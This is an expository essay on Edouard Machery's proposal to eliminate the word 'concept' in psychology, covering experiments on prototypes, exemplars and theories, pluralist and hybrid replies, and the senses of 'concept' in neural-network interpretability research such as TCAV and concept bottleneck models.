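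Experiments with healthy people on the dot task are no more decisive. Prototype and exemplar models both predict that people will accept the original pattern most often, so Smith and Minda measured how steeply acceptance falls as patterns become more distorted. Exemplar models predict a fairly shallow slope near the original, because even a perfectly typical pattern cannot be close to every studied pattern. Smith and Minda found a slope too steep for the exemplar model. Zaki and Nosofsky later showed that at least part of the steepness came from other properties of the patterns, and concluded that the task could not distinguish between the models.

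Brain imaging offers another way to look for two systems. Two earlier imaging studies disagreed. One found activity that matched the predictions of an exemplar model and none that matched those of a prototype model, while the other favoured prototypes. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, suspected that people could form both kinds of representation, and designed a task to encourage this. Participants in a scanner learned about two species of cartoon animals, "Febbles" and "Badoons", which differed in eight yes/no features. Every animal they studied differed from its species' prototype in two features, which is close enough to help people form a prototype. To encourage memory for individual animals, the researchers showed participants the animals with their labels, without asking them to guess or giving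 them feedback. Participants completed four rounds of study, each followed by a test, and then a longer final test.

Participants did better on animals closer to the prototypes, as both models predict. During the four rounds, they also got 83 percent of the animals they had studied right, compared with 77 percent of new animals equally close to the prototypes. Only the exemplar model predicts this difference. By the final test, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

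Bowman and colleagues also fitted both models to each participant's answers. In the first half of learning, the two models fit about equally well for 66 percent of participants. The prototype model fit better for 56 percent in the second half and for 66 percent in the final test. In scans from the learning phase, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus varied with an animal's similarity to the prototypes, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex varied with its similarity to the studied animals. In the final test, the scans showed only the link with similarity to the prototypes.

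This is better evidence for two kinds of representation than a comparison of separate experiments, because the same people showed signs of both during a single task. It is weaker evidence for two independent systems. Brain activity that varies with a model's predictions may not contribute to the person's decision, and nobody disabled one set of regions to see whether the other could still do the task. The models' predictions also overlap. Bowman and colleagues note that a prototype model would fit a person's answers quite well even if that person used only exemplars, and that when two models fit equally well, the person may be using either one or a mixture. The participants had also only just learned about Febbles and Badoons, and the task gave them no causal knowledge from which to form a theory. The study supports part of Machery's view, under conditions chosen to bring out that part.

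### Do different concepts need different processes?

Virtel and Piccinini doubted Machery's claim that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct processes. Their main objection was that a single process can use two kinds of knowledge. They considered a 1989 study by Malt to be Machery's best evidence. Her participants seemed to classify a new item by finding the old item most like it under some conditions, and by checking which typical features it had under others. Malt took the first to be exemplar-based categorization and the second to be prototype-based.

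Virtel and Piccinini reply that a single process might use both kinds of knowledge and draw on whichever suited the item. To show two processes, Malt would have needed to find that they produced different judgments, and she reported no such difference. She found that a preceding item could affect how quickly people answered when they seemed to be using exemplars, but it didn't change their answers.

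They also question whether Malt's participants had exemplars at all. Her first three experiments used drawings of real species. Each drawing showed a typical member of the species, with nothing to mark it as a particular animal, so a memory of it would be closer to a prototype. James Hampton similarly argued that a person's "exemplars" of a broad category such as vehicles may be cars, buses and bicycles in general, which are prototypes of narrower categories. Machery answers that people might instead remember particular vehicles, or that their concept of vehicles might be a set of prototypes. He admits that his book neglected such categories. Malt's other experiments used artificial categories, and Machery had already worried that people handle these with strategies they would not use elsewhere.

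The mathematics doesn't separate the processes either. Prototype models usually add similarities across features and exemplar models usually multiply them, but only by convention. A model that compared 1111 with each prototype by multiplying, giving a similarity of 1 to A's prototype and 0.0016 to B's, would still be a prototype model. Virtel and Piccinini conclude that Machery has no convincing evidence that prototypes and exemplars take part in different processes. They accept that there may be several kinds of concept, but suspect that he has divided them wrongly. Piccinini prefers to distinguish implicit concepts, which the language faculty cannot access directly, from explicit ones, which it can.

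In *The heterogeneity of knowledge representation and the elimination of concept* (2010), his reply to the commentators, Machery still denies that a single kind of concept could explain the findings. But he adds that even if people used prototypes and exemplars in the same process, they would use theories in a different one. Prototypes and exemplars work by similarity, and causal knowledge does not. He cites the causal asymmetry effect, in which people's confidence in a conclusion depends on the direction of cause and effect. For example, someone who learns that grass contains a certain chemical may expect to find it in cows, because cows eat grass. If she learns that cows contain it, she has less reason to expect it in grass, even though the similarity between cows and grass is the same in both cases.

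Virtel, in *A Response to Machery's Response*, a blog post from the same year, complains that this weakens the original claim and rests on the part Machery had supported least. A theory of dogs might just be a prototype with some causal information added, and people could use it in the same process as any other prototype. In the comments, Machery answers that he has weakened nothing, because he still believes that prototypes and exemplars belong to different processes and was only saying what would follow if they didn't. He also concedes that he had underestimated how hard it is to find evidence about the nature of mental processes. Piccinini replies that whether causal reasoning counts as comparing similarity depends on the measure of similarity, which could include causal information.

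A measure of similarity could change with the direction of cause and effect, but it would then have little in common with counting shared features. Machery has the stronger argument about theories. However, that argument gives him evidence for only two kinds of process, and he proposes to replace "concept" with three terms. A psychologist could accept all his evidence about causal reasoning and still treat prototypes and exemplars as two ways of storing the same sort of knowledge.

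Other commentators proposed different sources of unity. David Danks had shown that prototype, exemplar and theory models can all be written as graphical models. Machery points out that ecologists, neuroscientists and economists all use differential equations without studying the same kind of process. Yermolayeva and Rakison suggested that a single system develops exemplars, prototypes and theories one after another during childhood. Machery answers that the order isn't fixed, since physicians learn causes before cases, and he takes this to count against a single process of acquisition. But medical students learn causes first because they are taught in that order, and one learning system could produce different kinds of knowledge in whatever order the material arrived.

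### Does the same knowledge come to mind every time?

Machery's definition also requires that people retrieve the same knowledge in every context, which Barsalou doubts because people's judgments of what is typical vary so much. In an experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people who read about someone milking an animal on a farm judged cows and goats typical, while people who read about someone asking to ride an animal thought of horses and mules. Barsalou found that people rate birds differently when they take the point of view of someone from China, and that they gave the same individuals different typicality ratings when he presented them as kinds of teacher than when he presented them as kinds of programmer.

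Machery dismisses most of this evidence. He argues that animals people milk and animals people ride are different categories, so different animals should be typical of each. Likewise, someone who adopts another person's point of view is trying not to use her own concept. These replies seem right. Barsalou also found that different people's typicality ratings correlated at only about 0.5 (a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement), but each person could still have a stable concept. Machery relies instead on the correlation of about 0.8 between one person's ratings on two occasions. Two other findings support him. These ratings agreed even more closely when the second test came an hour or a day after the first, and ratings of very typical and very untypical items hardly changed.

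However, a person who repeats a rating task does so in much the same context as before. The correlation shows that her ratings are stable over time, but Machery needs to show that the same knowledge comes to mind in different contexts. Her ratings could agree just as well if she constructed a new concept each time from the same memories and instructions.

Studies that change the task are more relevant. Barsalou found that people think of the smell of skunks whatever the sentence is about. Jill Weisberg and colleagues taught people to use unfamiliar tools, then scanned their brains while they matched pictures of the tools. The task required only knowledge of shape, but brain areas that store information about how tools move also became active. Isabel Gauthier and Thomas James found something similar with invented objects called greebles. Just seeing a greeble activated hearing areas in people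 who had learned what sounds greebles make, and motion areas in people who had learned how they move. Machery can reasonably claim that people retrieve some information even when they don't need it.

Haley Vlach and colleagues replied with evidence from children. In one study, children learned a new name for an object and decided what else it applied to. They went by shape for rigid things and by material for soft ones when choosing one of three objects, but by shape for both when answering yes or no about each object. In other work, shifting the timing of the examples by seconds changed how children extended a category. Vlach and colleagues conclude that children form concepts on the spot. Machery accepts that context affects what people do, but notes that their reply doesn't address the evidence for default retrieval. The two sets of findings are compatible if, as he suggests, people adapt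 their default knowledge to the task.

Even if we accept that compromise, Machery still has to show that people retrieve a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory of the same category by default. The experiments on skunks, tools and greebles show only that some information comes to mind regardless of the task. Much of his evidence that people have all three comes from experiments in which the conditions brought out one of them. People seem to use theories when they reason aloud or are experts, and exemplars when the members of a category have little in common. If a theory of quarters comes to mind only when someone has to explain her answer, then by Machery's definition it is background knowledge and not a concept.

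Another commentator, Thomas Blanchard, came close to this problem when he observed that many experiments on theories give people plenty of time to answer. Machery replied that a slow answer can rely on default knowledge, but it can equally rely on background knowledge, and these experiments can't show which one people used. Machery could say that people always retrieve all three kinds of knowledge and that the conditions affect only which one they use. An experimenter could test this by adapting Barsalou's method to measure how quickly people confirm a typical property of dogs, a fact about a dog they know well, and a fact about what causes dogs' behavior. People would confirm each one after sentences that make it relevant and after sentences that don't. If context made little difference to any of the three, Machery would have much better evidence that each belongs to a concept. Machery himself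 says that psychologists do not yet know whether people's different ways of categorizing operate together outside the laboratory or only under different conditions.

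## If the kinds differ, must the word go?

Suppose Machery is right that a person has a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory of dogs, and that these contain different information and work differently. Psychologists might still have good reasons to keep the word "concept". The three could have the same function, or they could be parts of one concept. They could also belong together because they are all about dogs. Or Machery may demand too much of a scientific term.

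### Different structures with the same function

Weiskopf (2008), in *The plurality of concepts*, separates two assumptions that theorists often make together. One is that a person has only one concept of each category, so that we can talk about "the" concept of a mother. The other is that all concepts are the same kind of mental structure. A theorist can accept either without the other. Some psychologists think that people have just one concept of each category, but that concepts of animals differ in structure from concepts of artifacts. A prototype theorist could hold that a person has many concepts of mothers, all of them prototypes, some giving more weight to biological relatedness and others to care.

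Weiskopf and Machery reject both assumptions and agree about much of the evidence. But Weiskopf is a pluralist, meaning he thinks there are several kinds of concept and that the general word is still worth keeping.

He argues that psychologists introduce concepts to explain certain things people can do, so a concept is whatever mental structure enables people to do them. If several kinds of structure do this, there are several kinds of concept. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz clock have very different mechanisms, but both are clocks because they tell the time.

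For Weiskopf, a concept has to represent something, and people have to use it to categorize and draw inferences. It also has to combine with other concepts. Someone who can think about cats can think about angry black cats with one white paw, even if she has never seen one. Someone who can think that some clowns like firemen can also think that some firemen like clowns.

Taylor and Vosgerau (2019), in *The Explanatory Role of Concepts*, describe what pluralists think the general word "concept" adds. From "dogs are mammals and canines", a person can conclude that dogs are mammals. The inference depends on the form of the first thought, not on whether her concept of dogs is a prototype or a theory. A psychologist who had only a separate term for each kind would have to explain the same inference once for each. Pluralists make similar claims about learning and memory, for example that people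 can acquire any kind of concept by generalizing from examples or by being told.

Machery has already answered part of this by arguing that things can share a function without forming a natural kind, and that psychologists learn nothing from a property they had used to define concepts. *Keeping concepts in context* states more bluntly the worry that "concept" may be just a label for a "disunified and unsystematic grab-bag of representations".

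In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, a commentary on Machery's book, Weiskopf replies that psychologists did discover something, namely that explaining what people do requires a separate system of representations. Behaviourists tried to do without anything like concepts, and they failed. Creatures that have concepts can think about things they aren't perceiving and combine information from very different subjects, and nobody could have known by reflection alone that explaining these abilities would require such a system. This is a fair reply to the charge that concepts have their shared properties by definition. However, the failure of behaviourism shows only that people need some such system, not that the representations in it have much else in common, which is what Machery denies.

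Weiskopf also argues that psychologists need the word "concept" to tell some prototypes from others. The visual system may store prototypes of its own, which do not combine freely with a person's other thoughts. Machery could call the rest "prototypes used in higher cognition", but Weiskopf suspects that cognition counts as "higher" because it involves concepts, which would make the description circular. Machery can avoid this by listing the tasks he means, such as categorization, induction and planning, but the list would not explain why those tasks belong together.

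The ability of concepts to combine causes trouble for both Machery and Weiskopf. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it isn't a typical pet or a typical fish, so people can't work out what a typical pet fish is like by adding the two prototypes together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore concluded from such cases that prototypes can't be concepts. *Machery's Alternative to Concepts and the Problem of Content* (Pino and Aguilera, 2017) reports two replies from Machery. The first is that prototypes may combine in other cases, and the second is that psychologists' theories of concepts don't have to explain how thoughts combine. Weiskopf can't give the second reply because he made combination part of the definition of a concept, so if prototypes don't combine, they aren't concepts by his account.

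Pino and Aguilera add that existing models of how prototypes combine also rely on exemplars and theories. The psychologist James Hampton thinks this is a reason to keep "concept". If all three kinds of knowledge help people work out what a pet fish is like, psychologists need a name for what people are combining, and "prototype" is too narrow. Taylor and Vosgerau suggest that an eliminativist could reject the claim that people combine the three kinds of knowledge in this way. Machery can't do this, because he thinks a single process draws on all three when people combine concepts. He would have to say that people combine "bodies of knowledge", which is clumsy but possible.

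Mercier (2010), in *How to cut a concept?*, finds a different tension in Machery's position. Machery says that the interesting generalizations are about prototypes, exemplars or theories, not about concepts in general, but also that people can use all three to categorize. If they can, something must determine which one a person uses on a given occasion and which prevails when their results conflict, and findings about that mechanism would apply to all three. Alternatively, there may be no interesting generalizations about categorization either. Then each type of categorization probably relies on its own kind of concept, and Machery is wrong to think that people use several kinds for the same task.

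Machery can accept that there is such a mechanism, because he wants psychologists to study when people rely on a prototype rather than a theory. Their findings would explain how the mind chooses between the two, which needn't make prototypes and theories more alike. A commuter may have a settled way of choosing between the bus and her bicycle, but that doesn't give buses and bicycles more in common.

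### One concept with several kinds of knowledge

Hybrid theorists don't accept that a person has three concepts of dogs. According to Taylor and Vosgerau, eliminativists and pluralists assume that each representation is a prototype, an exemplar or a theory, and never more than one. Hybrid theorists think one representation can be all three, but doesn't have to be. For example, someone's concept of electrons might contain only theoretical knowledge, and her concept of dwarfs only typical features.

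Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique, whose defence of hybrid theories Taylor and Vosgerau quote, propose that different structures form one concept when they are functionally integrated. This means that the structures become active at the same time, in a way that matters to the task, and that this pattern stays much the same across different tasks involving the category.

Taylor and Vosgerau give an example of how timing could provide evidence that different kinds of knowledge belong to one concept. Suppose someone hears that Linda can afford to keep her dog because chew-toys and licence fees are cheap. Understanding the part about chew-toys requires knowledge of what dogs are typically like, while understanding the part about licence fees requires more theoretical knowledge. If these kinds of knowledge belonged to separate concepts, the listener should need extra time to switch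 between them. If she doesn't, Taylor and Vosgerau think there is good reason to believe that both belong to a single representation of dogs. They offer this as an illustration and don't cite an experiment that measured the switching time.

Such a result would not refute Machery. A fast switch would suggest that the two pieces of knowledge pass his Connection test. But he counts them as separate concepts if they fail any one of his tests, and he relies mainly on Coordination, which concerns conflicting judgments. By Vicente and Martínez Manrique's criterion, knowledge that is regularly active together can form one concept even if it sometimes supports opposite answers. They and Machery could therefore agree about everything that happens in a person's head and still disagree about how many concepts she has.

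Löhr defends the hybrid view from premises closer to Machery's own. He thinks Machery pays too much attention to quick answers and too little to what people conclude when they stop to think. A person may say that tomatoes are vegetables and also that they are fruit, but on reflection she may decide that they are fruit that shops put with the vegetables. She won't connect her beliefs about gold with her beliefs about water in this way, however long she thinks. Löhr concludes that her beliefs about tomatoes were connected all along and belong to one concept, even if her quick answers don't show the connection.

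Machery's test partly allows for reflection, because it counts a conflict only if the person regards both judgments as equally authoritative. He and Löhr could therefore settle much of their disagreement with the same experiment. Researchers would find familiar categories about which people give conflicting answers, give those people time to think, and ask whether they want to take one answer back. If people usually do, the conflicts are no evidence against hybrid concepts, even by Machery's standard. If they usually insist that both answers are right, that is a problem for Löhr, who accepts that a person whose judgments stayed uncoordinated might have two concepts of tomatoes. He doesn't think this would show that prototypes, exemplars and theories are never integrated, however.

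Rice (2014), in *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids*, combines the two views. He agrees with Machery that a person has several concepts of the same category, but he thinks each concept typically contains more than one kind of knowledge. The knowledge a person uses depends on the situation. For example, looking for a ball at Yankee Stadium requires different knowledge from looking for a child's soccer ball before practice. Rice thinks people put the relevant knowledge together first and then use the result to categorize or draw conclusions, whereas Machery thinks each kind of knowledge has its own process. Rice's version allows more flexible thinking, because one process can use whatever mixture of knowledge the situation calls for.

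Rice also doubts that the three kinds are as distinct as Machery's argument requires. People may form a prototype by abstracting from the individual dogs they remember, and their theory of dogs may incorporate both the prototype and the memories. He adds that Machery has no principled way to say how often someone must retrieve a piece of knowledge before it counts as default. This last complaint is weaker, because a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary.

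The way people combine concepts gives Rice better support. Someone who imagines a carpenter with a Harvard degree may use typical features of carpenters, her beliefs about what causes what, and her memory of a particular Harvard graduate who became a carpenter. Machery accepts that one process uses all three kinds of knowledge here. Rice can reasonably ask why the same should not be true of categorization, where the evidence for separate processes is weak.

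However, Rice does not defend the word "concept". He agrees with Machery that concepts are not a natural kind, and tells readers he will say little about elimination. Löhr also points out that someone could believe in hybrid concepts and still find them too varied to be a natural kind. If hybrid theorists are right, Machery is wrong about how many concepts of dogs people have, but psychologists would still need a reason to expect a concept of dogs to resemble a concept of electrons.

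### What makes them all concepts of dogs?

Functional integration can't be all that holds a concept together. Thinking about dogs may regularly bring leashes to mind, in many tasks and in ways that matter to them, yet a person's knowledge of leashes is not a concept of dogs. The obvious explanation is that this knowledge is about leashes, not dogs. Machery relies on the same idea when he says that a prototype and a theory are coreferential, meaning that both refer to dogs. Pino and Aguilera argue that he can't explain how they do this, because his view doesn't fit any of the main philosophical theories of content (what a mental state is about).

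Pino and Aguilera begin with a theory, going back to Gottlob Frege, that people think about things by way of senses, or ways of presenting them. "Water" and "H2O" have different senses but refer to the same substance. A prototype and a theory of dogs might likewise present the same animals in two ways. But modern philosophers in this tradition explain grasping a sense as possessing a concept, so Pino and Aguilera think Machery would be reintroducing concepts if he used this theory. This objection is not decisive, because Machery wants to eliminate only the psychologists' notion. He could use the philosophers' notion to explain what prototypes are about, though he would then have to admit that a full account of the mind needs concepts as those philosophers understand them.

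Another theory is that a representation gets its content from how a person uses it, including how it connects to her other representations. If she learns that guitars can be made of plastic as well as wood, her guitar prototype changes, and on a strict version of the theory it is no longer about the same thing. Some philosophers avoid this problem by saying that similar uses are enough for the content to stay the same. That might explain why two people's prototypes of dogs are both about dogs, but it doesn't help Machery explain how a prototype and a theory of dogs could both be about dogs. He insists that people use these in very different ways, so if use determines content, their content should differ too.

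In response to critics, Machery suggested a third theory, which Fodor had developed from Fred Dretske's work. On this theory, a representation is about squirrels if there is a lawful connection between squirrels and its occurrence. A person's prototype and theory of squirrels would refer to the same animals because the presence of squirrels causes her to retrieve both. Pino and Aguilera reply with the example of grandmothers. An old, gray-haired woman with no children may bring a person's grandmother prototype to mind, while a young-looking grandmother may not. Different women cause the person to retrieve the theory that grandmothers are mothers of parents. If the content of the prototype and the theory depends on what causes people to retrieve them, the two don't refer to the same people.

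Machery has two possible answers. He could say that the prototype and the theory share a small core of information, and that this core is what is connected to grandmothers. But he has argued that prototypes and theories have little in common, and Pino and Aguilera point out that the shared core would then do what we expect a concept to do. Or he could say that the young-looking grandmother would have brought the prototype to mind if she had been more typical. But a good fake, such as cubic zirconia, looks just like a typical diamond, so appearance alone can't make a prototype about diamonds rather than about both stones. The prototype would have to rely on a theory of diamonds, and people's theories can be mistaken too.

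These difficulties are serious, but most would arise for anyone. Philosophers have no agreed account of how any mental state comes to be about something, and a pluralist who says that a prototype and a theory are both concepts of dogs has to explain how both can be about dogs, just as Machery does. Hybrid theorists have a slightly easier task, since they can say that the one concept refers to dogs and its parts needn't do so separately. The objection does show that Machery can't treat coreference as a minor detail, because his claim that people have several concepts *of the same thing* depends on it.

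The word could also be kept for a broader type that includes the different kinds. According to Pino and Aguilera, Susan Schneider argued that prototypes and theories could belong to the same type of concept, despite working differently, if they get their content from the same connection to the world. Similarly, pyrite, topaz and quartz are all minerals, though they differ in many ways. Edwards also accepts that prototypes, exemplars and theories are a mixed group, but regards them as different structures that implement one coarser notion of a concept.

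On this view, if a boy has only a prototype of dogs and a vet has an elaborate theory, both still have a concept of dogs. That would answer Rey's question about what psychologists are comparing when they compare people. But the general word "concept" would then describe very little of how either of them thinks. Almost all of Machery's practical advice would still apply, because a psychologist who wanted to predict how quickly the boy recognizes a dog would still have to ask about his prototype.

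Another proposal is to look at where concepts come from. In *Concepts: Pluralism, Etiology, and Neural Implementation*, Joe McCaffrey discusses Muhammad Ali Khalidi's book *Cognitive Ontology*, which classifies mental kinds partly by their causal history and by factors outside the mind. Young children recognize living things by the way they move, while adults also understand them in relation to death. McCaffrey takes Khalidi to be saying that both have the concept ALIVE, since children can talk with adults about living things and will eventually acquire the adults' understanding. McCaffrey suggests that if such factors help determine what counts as a concept, pluralists have a new reason to group prototypes with theories.

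Khalidi corrected this reading in a comment on McCaffrey's post. In his view, the child's prototype belongs to a different psychological kind from the concept ALIVE and is not an early version of it, and children typically acquire the concept only at around ten. He does think that we sometimes credit young children with a concept they can't yet reason with, such as ANIMAL, partly because they are in contact with the same things in the world as adults. Causal history may therefore help explain why a child and an adult have the same concept, but it doesn't show that prototypes and theories are the same kind of thing, and Khalidi distinguishes them.

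### How demanding should the standard be?

Machery relies heavily on the type of information concepts contain to decide whether they are a natural kind, which Löhr thinks is the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a man believes that apples must have a certain shape, when they only typically have it. In an ordinary shop he will recognize apples as quickly as anyone else. According to Löhr, he is quick because the right information comes to mind at the right moment, and this depends on how his memory is organized. If the same organization makes information about typical features available in one situation and causal information in another, concepts may share an important property after all.

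Löhr is probably right about quick recognition in familiar surroundings, but the type of information matters elsewhere. Someone who thinks that dogs typically, but not necessarily, come from other dogs may be less sure what to call an animal after surgery than someone who thinks that dogs must come from other dogs. And people more readily expect a chemical in grass to turn up in cows than a chemical in cows to turn up in grass, because of their belief about which causes which. That belief has to come to mind to have any effect, but how easily it comes to mind doesn't explain why they draw the conclusion more readily in one direction.

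Löhr also thinks concepts don't need to be stable. In logic, the word "table" must mean the same thing in "all tables are made of wood" and "this is a table", or it doesn't follow that this is made of wood. But Machery is talking about the beliefs people use to sort things, and these could vary from one occasion to another and still be about tables. If psychologists stopped requiring a concept to consist of knowledge that people retrieve every time, they could look for what unifies the larger, more changeable body of knowledge. Löhr does not claim to have shown that this body of knowledge is a natural kind, only that Machery hasn't ruled it out.

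A less demanding standard might let concepts qualify as they are. *Natural Kinds and Concepts* points out that biologists work with very mixed groups. Predators differ in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and even members of the same species differ. Species are not much of a problem for Machery, who requires only that members *tend* to share properties. Predators are more like concepts, because they mainly share a role. Ecologists keep the word "predator" because it helps them describe how animals as different as spiders and wolves affect the populations they eat. Weiskopf needs comparable findings about concepts. People can combine concepts and use them in inferences, which is a start, but his critics can reasonably ask for findings that go beyond the role he used to define concepts.

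Psychologists could also keep a word that doesn't name a natural kind. Pino Rojas (2016), in *A Defence of the Theoretical Relevance of the Term 'Concept'*, argues that cognitive science is still so immature that applying strict standards could force researchers to give up many useful terms. "Concept" connects research on word meaning, how children's thinking develops and how people categorize. Pino and Aguilera cite a similar argument by Fiona Cowie, who thinks scientists should keep an imprecise notion if it belongs to a flourishing research programme and they have nothing better.

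Machery doesn't apply his standard automatically either, so the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. He places it on those who want to keep "concept", whereas Pino Rojas would give a young science more leeway. Machery would add that psychologists do have better terms, namely "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory".

But it isn't clear that these are the right replacements. Poirier and Beaulac argued that if psychologists accept Machery's proposal, the list should also include definitions. They would count prototypes, exemplars and theories as automatic and implicit, and definitions as explicit and under a person's control. Piccinini and Scott suggested in 2006 that concepts split into kinds, and Piccinini has since divided them by whether the language faculty can access them. Weiskopf includes ideals, norms and some perceptual and linguistic representations. Machery expects further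 kinds, so a longer list doesn't refute him. Still, as long as psychologists disagree about what belongs on the list, they have some use for a general word for the things they are trying to list.

### Can psychologists' explanations decide?

Taylor and Vosgerau argue that we can't settle whether to keep the word "concept" by waiting to see whether the most successful psychological explanations mention concepts, because the camps disagree about what needs explaining. Suppose people classify some animals by their typical features and others by their origins. An eliminativist sees several abilities, each with its own explanation. A pluralist sees one general ability that people exercise in several ways. A hybrid theorist also sees one ability, which always uses the same kind of integrated concept. Each camp can claim to have the best explanation of the facts as it describes them. To choose between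 the descriptions, psychologists would already need to know which camp was right.

Taylor and Vosgerau compare this with a well-known reasoning task. People are bad at testing an abstract rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", but much better at testing a rule that anyone who drinks alcohol must be over 21. One interpretation is that people have a general ability to reason about "if" statements, which works better with some subjects than with others. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby concluded from the same results that people have no such general ability, only an ability to deal with social rules.

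The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show that evidence can never decide between the two interpretations. Researchers could test people on rules that are concrete without being social, for which the interpretations predict different scores. Taylor and Vosgerau also mention two accounts of short-term memory. In one, it holds about seven items, and in the other, one part of it holds about two seconds of speech. These accounts make different predictions about how many long words a person can remember.

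Taylor and Vosgerau's claim about timing is also doubtful. They say an eliminativist would probably deny that the time people take to switch between kinds of knowledge is relevant, since fast switching would count against eliminativism. But Machery uses reaction times as evidence, both for default retrieval and for conflicts between concepts, so he could hardly dismiss them when they favoured a hybrid theory. Measurements can therefore help to settle his disagreement with the hybrid theorists.

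Taylor and Vosgerau's argument is stronger when it comes to eliminativists and pluralists. Machery and Weiskopf can accept the same experiments, kinds of representation and processes. They can still disagree about whether there is also a single ability to categorize, which the general word "concept" helps to explain, but that looks more like a choice about how to describe the results than a further result.

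### What the parties disagree about

| | A person's concepts of dogs | What concepts have in common | Keep the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machery | Several, each of one kind | Too little to matter | No |
| Weiskopf | Several, each of one kind | Their function | Yes |
| Rice | Several, each typically mixing kinds | Too little to form a natural kind | Leaves this open |
| Löhr | Probably one, which includes all three kinds of knowledge | How memory links the knowledge | Yes, for now |
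| Edwards | One, which different structures can implement | A coarser notion that each implements | Yes |

Machery's dispute with the hybrid theorists is partly empirical. Experiments could test whether people take back one of two conflicting answers when they reflect, and whether moving between typical features and causal knowledge takes extra time. The results would matter even if nobody cared about the word "concept", because they would show how people's knowledge is organized. Some of the dispute would remain, since Vicente and Martínez Manrique count concepts without asking whether a concept's parts agree.

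Machery and Weiskopf both think that people have several kinds of concept. They disagree mainly about what is enough to unite those kinds. Weiskopf accepts a shared function, while Machery wants many other shared properties. More experiments on prototypes are unlikely to change either man's mind. Machery would have a reason to reconsider if a substantial set of findings held for every kind of concept and didn't simply follow from the definition.

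Whether the word is useful is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how it affects psychologists' work. Machery thinks "concept" holds their research back, while his opponents think it helps them compare people and connect different areas of research. Neither side has offered much evidence about how the word has affected research. Even without that evidence, psychologists can adopt the most practical part of Machery's proposal, which is to say "prototype", "exemplar" or "theory" whenever they mean one in particular. They can still use "concept" when they mean whatever allows a person to think about dogs at all.

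## How many different things do interpretability papers call a concept?

Interpretability researchers usually state exactly what they compute, so it is easier to tell what they mean by "concept" than what psychologists mean. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and a researcher reports that it relied on the concept "striped". She could mean a score that the network has learned to raise when people would call something striped, a direction in the network's activations, or a group of image patches that the network treats as alike. Papers use the word in at least eight such senses, and a claim can be true in one sense but false in another.

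### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is whatever inside a system carries the information, from its content, which is what the information is about. In the printed word "stripes", the ink is the vehicle and stripes are the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the distinction to interpretability researchers because it separates whether a network represents stripes from which part of the network does so, for example a single neuron or a combination of many.

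Researchers often blur the two when they use the word "feature", which many of them prefer to "concept". As Williams and colleagues point out, a feature is sometimes a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even researchers who use it only for vehicles don't agree on which ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that it can refer to:

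- an individual neuron
- a direction in activation space
- an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns
- a node in a circuit, meaning a part of the network that helps to produce a particular behaviour

All four are internal parts of a network that researchers can alter. Joshi and colleagues themselves use "concept" more abstractly, for any subspace of a representation, whether or not it means anything to people.

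The distinction also helps to sort the uses of "concept". Some researchers choose a content, such as stripes, and look for its vehicle. They may pick the wrong part of the network, or one that also carries something else. Others find a vehicle and then try to work out its content, which they may misdescribe.

### Starting from a content

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from annotators, who mark each training photograph as, for example, striped or not striped. In a version that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the concept is a function that gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that it shows something striped. Mistakes are easy to define because the number should be high for photographs labeled striped and low for the others. Annotators may disagree about whether a tabby cat is striped, but that is a problem with the labels.

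Later designs made it less clear which part of the model is the concept. The concept embedding model, introduced in 2022, gives each attribute a list of numbers. The model calculates one score for "striped" from the list, but it uses the entire list to name the animal. According to Barez and colleagues, this makes the model more accurate but lets information that people can't interpret leak through. The score could match the annotators' labels perfectly while the final answer depends on something else in the list.

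Researchers can also look for a chosen content in a trained network. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which trains a linear probe to separate the user's examples of, for example, striped things from examples of other things. The probe classifies a picture as striped if w · z + b is above zero, where z is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction called a concept activation vector.

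TCAV then measures whether this direction affects the network's answers. Given 100 photographs of zebras, for example, the researcher calculates for each one whether a small push along the direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 80 of them, the result is 0.8.

The probe has clearly failed if it can't sort new pictures. The failure is harder to notice if all the striped examples are fabrics, because the direction may then represent fabric and the probe will still do well on test pictures from the same collection. Only the examples define "striped" for the probe, so choosing them carelessly changes which concept the researcher is studying.

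Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to prevent this when they built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in language models. They defined each concept and had a language model write pairs of sentences with the same structure, only one of which fitted the definition. One pair for ambition was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". They then used a language model to check the labels, having first refined its instructions until its labels matched people's on more than 90 percent of at least 360 examples.

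They say their idea of a concept comes from prototype theory, and they define a concept as "an entity characterized by a set of features used to determine ...". But the probe is trained on labelled sentences, between about 8,000 and 15,000 per concept, and not on the list of features. "Ambition" therefore refers in turn to a definition, a set of sentences and a direction in activation space, and something could go wrong at each step.

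A linear probe can only divide activation space with a flat boundary. Suppose that, along one axis, striped animals lie near −2, striped clothes near 2, and everything plain near 0. No single threshold separates the striped things from the plain ones, but the rule "more than 1 away from zero" does. In 2022, Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar allowed for such cases by treating a concept as a region of activation space, which a nonlinear probe can find. Lee and colleagues note that this makes the link between a concept and its vehicle harder to interpret. A more flexible boundary can also fit chance patterns in the examples, so testing it on new examples is especially important.

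Other researchers have found that networks represent some contents along a curved line or surface. A closed loop would suit the angle of a stripe better than a straight line, because a stripe looks the same after turning 180 degrees. If a researcher claims to have found such a loop, moving an activation part of the way round it should make the network respond as if the stripe had turned. Otherwise, the loop would only describe how the activations are arranged.

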